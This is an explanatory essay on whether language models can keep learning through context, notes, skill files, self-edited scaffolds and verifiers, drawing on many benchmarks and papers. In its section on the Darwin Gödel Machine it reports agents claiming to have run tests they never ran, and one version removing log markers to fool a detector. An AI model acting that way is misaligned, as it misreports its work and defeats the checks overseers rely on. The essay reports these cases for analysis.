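Byrnes asks readers to imagine a transformer that watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout. The program changes its weights over a million steps and gradually becomes skilled. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and ask it to continue the record of the program's play. Byrnes expects it to copy the program's style at the level it has seen, but not to go on improving for another ten million moves. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the program's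 weights using only its own temporary activations. He accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, but he thinks real transformers can't, even with all ten million moves in the context window.

Part of his reason is how information moves through a transformer. At any layer, a position can use earlier positions' results only from the layers below. The result of layer 7 at the 12th token, for example, can never reach layer 4 at the 72nd token. A longer text therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps in one pass.

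As a toy example, suppose a model has 60 layers and needs four of them to combine a new concept with the concepts it builds on. If every concept is explained only in the context window, the model can handle a chain of at most 15, each building on the one before. A concept learned in training needs far fewer layers, since the model may recognise the word for it in the first few and have the rest free for using it.

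The model can get past this limit by writing, because it feeds each token it produces back into the bottom layer. A 60-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens performs 600,000 layers of computation in sequence. But only the chosen token passes from the top layer back to the bottom. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries less than 17 bits, while the top layer holds thousands of numbers. The richer results remain in storage, but only the upper layers can use them.

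### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. After training the model, they put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail.

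Linear algebra has many concepts that are explained in terms of one another, such as matrices, bases, rank, determinants and eigenvectors. A typical textbook sentence relates one of them to another, so it means nothing to a reader who knows neither. After a few weeks of study, a human beginner can understand that sentence because her brain has changed. The frozen model processes the first page with the same weights every time, and whatever it writes on its scratchpad is more text of the same kind, which it must also make sense of in a single pass. Byrnes adds that Arthur Cayley's own notes from when he was inventing the matrix would not solve the model's problem, just as a student's finished notes would be of little use to her younger self.

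Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that people doing very original work report models slipping back into familiar concepts, and that models struggle with strange private codebases. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits others. Companies would still pay for data if learning from context worked but was slower or more expensive than learning in training, and models may struggle with a private codebase because it is large.

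### Can a model write its own textbook?

A commenter named Alex gave the most developed reply. He accepted that current models would probably fail the linear algebra test, but thought that further scaling might produce models that pass. He argued that changing the weights and changing the activations differ little in principle in their effect on the next token. A model could work something out in its upper layers and write it down as a clear explanation. On later passes, the lower layers could process the explanation, and the activations stored at the explanation's final full stop could hold a usable representation of the new concept. The model could then build the next concept on that one.

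Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, so adding the model's notes would only make them longer. He doubts that any textbook could teach eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no prior exposure to matrices.

Alex then suggested that the model could learn to write for itself. Reinforcement learning could reward it for finding analogies that suit its own early layers. It could write ten explanations of the same idea, notice when one wasn't working and try another. This might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra. He admitted he found the idea a little less plausible than when the exchange began, and that a different learning method might be needed.

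The number of layers limits what a model can do in one pass, but it does not alone determine how much the model can learn within its context window, because an idea can take many steps to find and very few to use. Factoring 3,599 by hand takes a while, but anyone who reads "59 × 61" can use the answer at once. If most of a new field can be condensed like this, a model could make a lot of progress by writing down each result and building on it. If using the field requires keeping track of many unfamiliar relationships at once, the notes will help much less. Linear algebra seems to have some of both. A novice can follow a recipe for computing eigenvalues, but extending the theory requires knowing why the recipe works.

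Another participant, who found Byrnes broadly convincing, asked what would happen if a redesigned transformer could pass its top-layer results back to the first layer. A sceptic might say that the first layer's weights would still contain no knowledge of linear algebra. An optimist could answer that they wouldn't need any, because the weights would supply a rule for learning and the understanding would be in the activations. Byrnes accepts a version of this answer in principle, since a network with a billion numbers of internal state could use them to imitate the billion weights of another learner. But he doesn't believe that training would ever find such a solution, or that anyone could afford to run it.

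Byrnes's claim is therefore about what is practical, and such claims have a mixed record. One commenter said that ten years earlier, the same argument would have persuaded him that a fixed model could not do eight hours of expert programming, which requires at least some learning about an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this is not learning in his sense, because a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but his reply makes his view hard to test on ordinary work, since training data now cover almost all of it. A proper test would need a model whose training data left out a large area of knowledge.

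Alex also doubted that passing the test matters much for the near future. He thought AI research could make plenty of progress with the well-developed concepts it already has from statistics, computer science and engineering. If so, a model that would fail Byrnes's test could still automate a good deal of AI research and help build its successors.

### A model from 1930

The closest thing to such a test comes from Talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Talkie can't be used for Byrnes's exact experiment because linear algebra was developed before 1931. But digital computers and programming languages came later, and the researchers tested whether models like Talkie could learn Python from examples.

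The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. For each problem, they put some randomly chosen Python functions in the context window and gave the model 100 attempts, counting the problem as solved if any attempt worked. They tested a series of models trained on old text and matching models trained on the modern web, which contains code. The old-text models did much worse, though they improved slowly and steadily as the researchers used more computing power.

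All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the context window. In the most striking case, the context window contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

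That may be too generous, because 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model makes the right change only 1% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A model that tends to copy a nearby program and change a character or two would sometimes produce the minus sign by chance, without having learned what an inverse is. Talkie has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so modern text got through the filter on its training data. The researchers do not report finding code in that text, but they can't easily rule it out.

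This test does not refute Byrnes's prediction, but it is weak evidence for it. According to the model card *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, Talkie's context window holds 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of print. That is enough for a few functions but far too little for a textbook, and the test gave the model no explanatory lessons to work through. Talkie is also weak by current standards, partly because machines transcribed its old books badly. In controlled experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

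The slow improvement with scale is therefore the more interesting result, and it slightly supports Alex's view. In April 2026 the team was training a larger model at about the level of GPT-3, and estimated that it could collect enough old text to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT. Testing that model with a long context window, a Python manual and time to reason in writing would be much closer to the experiment Byrnes has in mind.

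### Modern models with unfamiliar material

Modern models have much longer windows, but to test learning within them, researchers have to find material the models did not see in training. One popular choice is Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a grammar book and a word list in its context window, translated Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

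This result would count against Byrnes if the models had learned from the grammar book's interrelated explanations, but the book also contains many example sentences with translations. In 2025 Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the two and found that models from 2024 got nearly all the benefit for translation from the examples. This is roughly what Byrnes would expect, though his reason may be wrong. Ideas such as "verb" and "possessive" were already in the models' weights, so the explanations shouldn't have been gibberish to them. The models may just have been bad at applying a rule from page 200 to the sentence they were translating, and better training could fix that without any new way of learning.

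CL-bench, a benchmark from early 2026, is broader. Experts wrote 500 long contexts containing invented, obscure or very recent material, such as the rules of a made-up game or the laws behind a set of experimental data. They added 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

These scores understate how much the models learned, because a model solves a task only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the checklists average about 17 items. If a model met each item 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve $0.92^{17} \approx 24\%$ of the tasks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have learned most of what it needed from most of the contexts. It is also several releases behind the leading models of autumn 2026. But even a small error rate matters for an agent that must build on its own results,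 because an early mistake affects every later step that depends on it.

Both measurements test little more than the first rung of Byrnes's ladder, which is whether a model can apply new material that a person has already organised. Byrnes is asking whether the model could then criticise the material, add to it and use the additions to make more, for the equivalent of a century. A high score on CL-bench would show that a model can learn from organised material, but not that it could have produced that material itself.

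### Between context and weights

For most everyday purposes, studying may be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make something like continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Its examples also show that some models still treat anything at the start of the window as important. When the context included an irrelevant note about apples, Claude ignored it, while Kimi always mentioned it. A growing window can therefore hurt a model's performance on a task as well as help it, unless the model also learns what to disregard.

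Useful context also has to remain available after the task ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that language models often learn a new task well in context, but that there is no universal method for retaining what they learned beyond that context. It calls the boundary between context and weights artificial. Animals' separate systems for short-term and long-term memory overlap in time, with changes at synapses lasting from milliseconds to a lifetime, but context and weights do not. Developers can move material from context into weights through further training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) does this by having a model that sees a demonstration teach a copy of itself that doesn't.

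Training can also improve the activations themselves. A model normally produces its stored keys and values by reading the text once. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) proposes using orders of magnitude more computation to produce them in advance, which is worthwhile when many users will ask about the same long document, such as a codebase. The method freezes the model's weights and uses gradient descent to train a small set of keys and values to use in place of the document.

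The method is meant to save memory, but it also gets around part of the serial-depth argument. When a model reads text, the keys and values at each layer can hold only what the layers below have computed. Trained keys and values don't have this limit, so they could give an early layer the result of a very long computation. They also come from a real learning algorithm that runs for many steps, which Byrnes says is needed, although the model's weights don't change. However, they can store much less than the weights can, and someone still has to supply the document.

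## Notes, skill files and tools that a system makes for itself

A cartridge stores a document that somebody else supplied, but an agent can also write its own notes and small programs. Transformer compares a model that works from stored notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Such a model could still learn a lot, since scientists also rely on notes they have half forgotten. But the agent has to record useful information, find it again, and delete anything that turns out to be wrong.

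### The life of one lesson

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has agents answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. Its column names are obscure, and it stores electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats some columns.

Suppose an agent's first answer about an electronics price is 100 times too high. It inspects the result, realizes the price column is in cents, and writes this in a file. In a later session it reads the note and gets the price right on the first try. If the data is later migrated, the agent checks whether the note still holds and corrects or deletes it if not, though it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

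The agent may draw the wrong lesson. If it writes "prices are in cents", it will get the price of everything except electronics wrong. In the benchmark's sales forecasting task, one agent concluded from its feedback that it had overestimated New York sales of several products, including a king bed frame, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next feedback, it concluded that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The agent reacted only to the latest result, whereas a person would probably have settled somewhere in between, as Asawa pointed out in a talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026).

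An agent can lose useful detail when it rewrites its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", which can happen when a model rewrites all its notes after each task. In one case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model sometimes wrote that the previous content was "preserved" instead of copying it out, which erases the old notes if the scaffold saves only what the model writes.

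Then the agent has to find the lesson and see that it applies. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents helpful instructions under increasingly realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when the agents had to decide whether to open the instructions, and again when irrelevant instructions were also present. Finding the note may not be enough. In an epidemiology task from *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema". It submitted the same survival estimates for all 28 and scored almost nothing.

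Saved programs carry an extra risk, because an agent may run one without examining it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested *skill files*, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. In one test, a model wrote its own skill file for calculating the mass of a scanned object. The model stated confidently in the file that the scan was in millimetres and included a script with the matching conversion. Two fresh sessions ran the script and submitted masses that were wrong by a factor of 1,000. The team later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption may have been defensible, but neither session checked it.

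These failures compound. If an agent has an 85% chance of succeeding at each of four steps (drawing the right lesson, keeping it intact, finding it and applying it), the lesson helps only $0.85^4 \approx 52\%$ of the time. Lessons that are wrong or out of date can also make an agent perform worse than one with no memory.

### Voyager's library of programs

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released in 2023, was an early demonstration that saved programs can build on one another. In Voyager, GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. It proposed a goal based on the player's possessions and surroundings, wrote a program to achieve it, and revised the program using error messages and feedback from the game. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the program had worked. If it had, the scaffold saved it with a description. For each new goal, the scaffold retrieved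 the five most relevant saved programs for GPT-4 to use. A program for making an iron pickaxe could therefore call earlier ones for mining and smelting.

In 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods the team compared it with. Without the library, its progress flattened in the later stages. Without the check on whether a program had worked, it found 73% fewer items. When the researchers put Voyager in a new world with no possessions but with its library intact, it completed four tasks it had not practised.

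This is the whole learning loop on a small scale, and the system chose its own goals. But the web is full of Minecraft guides, so GPT-4's training data already covered what a pickaxe is made of and what it is for. The library mostly turned this knowledge into working code. The game also helped a great deal with selection, because code that tries to make a pickaxe from the wrong materials fails.

### A program that solved 99 puzzles out of 100

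Dynamic Cheatsheet works with any model and keeps its memory as ordinary text. For each problem $x_i$, the model reads the current memory $M_i$ and writes a solution $\tilde{y}_i$. A second call to the model, the curator, then updates the memory:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The curator has no access to the correct answer, so it has to judge the solution itself. In another version, the system first looks up the three most similar earlier problems and the model's own answers to them, then updates the memory before solving the new problem.

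Its most famous result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). With a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles. With the memory, it wrote a Python program early in the sequence that tries every possibility. Four numbers have 24 orders, there are 64 ways to choose the three operations, and there are 5 ways to place the brackets:

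$$24 \times 64 \times 5 = 7{,}680$$

A computer can try them all in a moment. The curator saved the program, GPT-4o reused it on later puzzles, and its success rate reached 99%.

The memory system also came with better instructions than the plain prompt, including advice on writing and running code, so the plain prompt is not quite the right comparison. Suzgun and colleagues therefore tested the same instructions with a permanently empty memory. In the table, "with memory" means the version that looks up similar problems, and all figures are percentages of problems solved.

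| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Better instructions, empty memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Filling in missing operators in equations | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| AIME maths problems, 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
| AIME maths problems, 2020–24 | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
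| Engineering questions | GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Memory accounted for most of GPT-4o's improvement on the Game of 24. But GPT-4o could already write the program, and asking it for a brute-force search would probably have produced much the same result. So the memory seems to have elicited an existing ability. It preserved a good idea so that the model didn't have to think of it 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and it barely improved.

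On the AIME, an American high-school competition, about two-thirds of Claude's improvement came from the better instructions, and GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the memory. The Game of 24 suits this kind of learning unusually well, since one program solves every puzzle and it's easy to check whether an answer equals 24. Suzgun and colleagues found that memory helped most when problems had a similar structure. Smaller models gained less, partly because they produced too few correct solutions to build a useful memory.

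### Keeping notes without rewriting them

To prevent context collapse, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) never rewrites its notes in full, but keeps them as separate entries in a "playbook". After each task, one call to the model reviews what went well or badly, and another turns that review into small additions and corrections. An ordinary program merges these into the playbook, so a bad summary can't erase the other entries.

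On AppWorld, an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without ACE and 57.2% with it. The system had no correct answers to learn from, but it got feedback from whether its code ran and what the apps returned. On a task of labelling figures in financial documents, which gave it no comparable feedback, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, so a better way of keeping notes evidently doesn't ensure that a system keeps the right ones.

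ACE builds its notes by following a procedure that people designed. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent revises that procedure, which changes part of the update rule $U$. The paper reports that training was 13.6 times faster than with ACE and required 4.8 times fewer attempts at the tasks. But faster training on one set of tasks doesn't mean that the improvement will continue.

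### Manuals by people and manuals by models

SkillsBench measures how much skill files written by people can help AI agents. Li and colleagues collected 87 professional tasks, each with an automatic checker, and ran them with and without the files on 18 combinations of model and scaffold. On average, the skill files raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, agents had to find which river gauging stations had recorded floods. Without the skill file, they improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The file named the standard method that American government hydrologists use and explained which functions to call, and agents that had it succeeded 68.5% of the time.

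The average probably overstates what a typical skill file does. The team selected skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The flood method is also well documented, so the models had presumably learned it in training, and the skill file specified when to use it. Still, a 67-point improvement from a short text shows how much ability a model can have without using it. An agent that could write such texts for itself would become far more useful without changing its weights.

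Skill files that the systems wrote for themselves lowered their scores. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fell from 43.0% without skill files to 34.9% with its own. Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Google's equivalent, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 36.0% to 24.5%. Human-written files raised the three systems' scores by 18 to 25 points.

The experiment did not test whether models can learn from their own work, because the model that wrote the skill file had instructions not to solve the task. It had to write a manual for a job it had never done, and a fresh session then had to use that manual. In one case, the writing session had already produced a correct 3D file, but saved it in a temporary folder and ran out of time while still working on the manual.

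The team audited 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the second session never opened the self-written files. The team chose runs with extreme results, so the proportion may not be typical. But unread instructions can hardly cause an 11-point drop by themselves, which suggests that something else differed in these runs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of SkillsBench in which self-written skills were only 1.3 points worse than none. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks and instructions have changed between versions, so the difference between 1.3 and 11 points doesn't mean that models got worse at writing skills. Self-written skills had no average benefit in either version, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

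In the clearest success, Claude Code had to repair a web page whose layout jumped around. It succeeded with a skill file it had written itself but failed with one written by a human. The model had written its file in the same environment where it was later tested, and the file listed the exact components at fault and the identifiers that the checker would look for. It would be little help to someone repairing a different web page.

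### Does experience help over a sequence of tasks?

Unlike the *Continual Learning Exam*, the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues separates learning from prior ability. The researchers run every system twice on the same problems. In one run it keeps its memory, and in the other the researchers wipe the memory after each problem. They then calculate what share of the possible improvement the memory delivered:

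$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{wiped}}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. On the database questions, agents get a higher reward for using fewer queries. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 0.21 with its memory wiped and 0.55 with it intact, out of a maximum of 1. Its gain was about (0.55 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), which is 43.6% when calculated from the unrounded averages.

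Most results were weaker. Across six fields, including software engineering, radio monitoring, epidemiology and poker, the best system had an average gain of 25.4%. It was also among the simplest, as it just kept the whole record of earlier problems in the context window of Sonnet 4.6, with no notes or retrieval. With GPT-5.4, the same approach gained 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model edited itself and 8.6% for ACE, the most expensive system in the test.

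Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which automatically extracts notes and retrieves the ten most relevant, tied with plain context at a gain of 20.2%. The sequences also had only 12 to 120 problems each, and a longer history would eventually overflow the context window. Asawa accepted in his talk that critics could fairly say the tasks did not test plain context hard enough.

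This result reverses an earlier one. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, putting the full history in the context window lowered GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.0% to 13.3%, while an edited memory raised it to 40.0%. One likely reason for the reversal is that newer models make better use of long contexts. If so, some memory systems may be compensating for a weakness that training is gradually removing.

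Notes can also hurt performance. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 units when the researchers wiped its notepad after every hand, but only 115 when it kept its notes. It may have drawn firm conclusions about its opponents from too few hands. But the same model with the same notepad outscored every other system in sales forecasting, where the agent forecasts the same products year after year and earlier results remain useful.

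The researchers also looked at the first problem after each change in conditions, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with plain context, showed almost no gain on these problems. They had adapted to repeated problems of one kind, then lost the benefit when the conditions changed. Chen and colleagues found something similar when their agents moved between kinds of task.

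Even a perfect gain would not be evidence of new general competence, because the benchmark is designed to measure local knowledge. Its tasks depend on hidden facts that no model could have learned in training, such as the layout of a particular database, so even a strong model has to learn them to do well. Another benchmark, *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), has agents write and revise skill files over five streams of 100 tasks each, and compares them with agents that do every task independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses a series of machine-learning research problems, in which agents form hypotheses, run code and choose a final solution. These problems are more relevant to fast progress, because lessons about how to do research might help with a much wider range of problems than knowledge of one database's layout.

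### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent can edit its scaffold, the program that runs it, instead of adding to a folder of notes. The scaffold is code, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at improving its scaffold.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues described in 2025, edits its own code. The researchers first tested a basic agent on a set of tasks. The best version so far then read the records of earlier versions, picked an improvement and edited the agent's code. The researchers tested the new version and repeated the cycle. Over 15 rounds, SICA gave itself better tools for editing files and for finding where a program defines a particular function. Its success rate on real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

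SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs, but SICA's figures come from a random sample of 50. With so few, chance alone gives the 53% a margin of error of about 14 points either way:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

The system also used its benchmark scores to choose which version to keep, which tends to favour versions that scored well on those tasks by chance. Neither problem could plausibly explain a rise of 36 points, so the improvement was real, but its exact size is uncertain. The rewritten scaffold barely helped on hard mathematics and science questions, where performance already depended mostly on the underlying reasoning model and better file-editing tools added little.

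The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the following month, searches more widely by keeping an archive of many versions instead of always building on the best one. A version with a mediocre score can still become a parent, because it may contain an idea that proves useful later. Each parent analyzes its own failures, proposes a change and edits its own code to produce a child. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the experiment, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

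Two comparisons help explain why the system worked. When the researchers let it build only on its latest version, it reached 23% on SWE-bench. This fits Byrnes's emphasis on selection, since a system that can't return to earlier versions can get stuck with a bad edit. When they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the edits, the system reached 39%. The full system scored 11 points higher, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

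The agents could also game the score. Some versions claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers tried using the system to fix this, and scored its attempts with a detector that looked for markers in the agent's logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

In both projects, people controlled the outer procedure by choosing the tasks, running the tests and fixing the rules for which versions would have descendants. In terms of the distinction between self-directed and self-designed learning, the agents had taken over an important part of their own design, but people still decided what counted as better.

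### Do the gains carry over?

One advantage of written lessons over lessons in the weights is that another model can read them. In SkillsBench, the small model MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of tasks with human-written skill files, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without them. The best scaffold the Darwin Gödel Machine found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. This affects how fast a system can improve, since a company could release a new model without losing everything its agents had saved.

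Lessons transfer less well when the receiving model is weak. Suzgun and colleagues had mixed results when they gave smaller models the memories of larger ones, because a model may not be able to interpret or apply a strategy that it could not have found itself. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that its method loses 4 to 7% less performance than earlier methods when notes pass from a strong model to a weak one, so some loss apparently remains.

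Whether a saved item helps on other tasks depends on how general it is. A tool for editing files helps with almost any programming job, and a Darwin Gödel Machine agent that had improved itself on Python tasks also did better in other languages. But a brute-force solver for the Game of 24 is useless for a chemistry question. Scaffolds can matter in very different settings, including the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where changing how an agent manages its context can greatly affect its score. However, none of these experiments found an agent that used its notes to become good at a field its model knew little about.

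Elicitation explains much of the improvement in SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine because the model inside each system stayed the same throughout. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent only roughly matched the best hand-built open-source agents, and its useful inventions, such as viewing part of a file or making several attempts and picking the best, were mostly things engineers already did. Later, the team behind SWE-bench built a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model little more than a command line. With newer models, it solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Better weights had improved results more than the elaborate scaffolds had, and had made many of their features unnecessary.

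Gains from elicitation should level off once the scaffold draws out most of what the model can do, and adding more text doesn't seem to prevent this. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three human-written skill files, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The two groups contained different tasks, so the extra files may not have caused the smaller gain, but long instructions can easily obscure the useful part or conflict with one another.

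In the earlier toy calculation, learning avoids this levelling off only if $a$, the number of new lessons that each saved lesson leads to, is large enough. Most benchmarks of memory don't measure $a$. They test whether an agent can use a lesson, and a lesson about a database column rarely leads to another discovery. Voyager's programs that call other programs are some evidence that $a$ is above zero, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's extra 11 points are more direct evidence. But both systems had something outside the model that could reject bad ideas, the game for Voyager and software tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

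## Learning by experiment where the world gives the answer

Researchers call an outside check of this kind a *verifier*. With a verifier, a system can run the learning loop without good judgement of its own. It proposes something, tests it, keeps it if it passes, and starts the next proposal from what it kept. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes quotes Pope as saying that a system can improve by itself only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. A verifier gives the system this advantage wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it.

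The verifier has to be very accurate, though, because most proposals on a hard problem are wrong. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is right, and the verifier passes every right one but also lets through 1% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that pass is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

So about ten in every eleven ideas that the system keeps are wrong, and it will build on them. If the verifier never passes a wrong answer, everything the system keeps is right, and poor proposals only slow it down.

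### How AlphaZero passed its teachers

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, had a perfect verifier. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. For each position, a neural network produced a probability for every legal move, $p$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. Before moving, the program used the network to look ahead through many possible continuations. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. When the game ended, the rules gave the true result, $z$. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

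$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

where $\pi$ stands for the moves that the search preferred. (The full formula has another small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first part pulls the forecast towards what actually happened, and the second pulls the first guess towards the moves that the search found. The improved network then makes the next search better, so the next games are of a higher standard.

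A program that learns by copying masters cannot discover that a master's move was bad. AlphaZero could, because it learned from who won. DeepMind compared the two approaches using AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program of the same type that played only Go. The researchers trained one network on records of games between strong human players and another through self-play. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

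Self-play also has the advantage that the opponent is always exactly as good as the learner, so the games never become too easy or hopelessly hard. AlphaZero stored what it learned in its weights, so each gain carried over to all its later play. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, so what AlphaZero learned in one did not carry over to the others.

### Proof checkers and software tests

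Byrnes points out that proof assistants allow the same method in mathematics. Lean, the best known, lets a mathematician write a theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks that every step follows. An AI system can search for proofs, use Lean to discard the invalid ones and train on the rest. By 2025, when Byrnes was writing, developers had built several such systems, including DeepMind's AlphaProof.

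Mathematics is harder to learn by experiment than chess. Even two beginners will finish a game, and they can learn something from the result. But a beginner's attempts to prove a hard theorem will all fail, and after a hundred rejections the beginner still has little idea which attempt came closest. The system therefore needs a supply of problems that it can solve some of the time.

Lean also checks only the theorem as written. If a mistake in a definition means that no object fits it, any claim about "all such objects" is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and that it is worth proving.

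Software tests are weaker verifiers because they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, then get 2100 wrong. A person would probably make this mistake innocently, but a system that tries thousands of programs and keeps whatever passes will tend to find such gaps, even if none of the programs was written to exploit them.

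### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that runs this loop on computer programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other earlier programs as inspiration.
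2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores, and a language model proposes changes to the parent.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it, beginning with cheap tests so that hopeless candidates drop out early.
4. It adds the new program and its score to the database.

The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro share the second step. Flash is fast and produces many ideas, while Pro produces fewer but better ones.

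For many mathematical problems, each program is a search method rather than a direct construction of the answer. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. This makes good use of an expensive model, because a single call can start a search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, the successful programs tend to make big improvements to a crude object, while later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

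Its best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, for matrices that may contain complex numbers. One multiplication sounds like a trivial saving, but the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of blocks give

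$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 0.90$$

or about 10% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. To get there, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to an ordinary optimisation program. Among other things, it added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values, which helped because the final method had to be exact.

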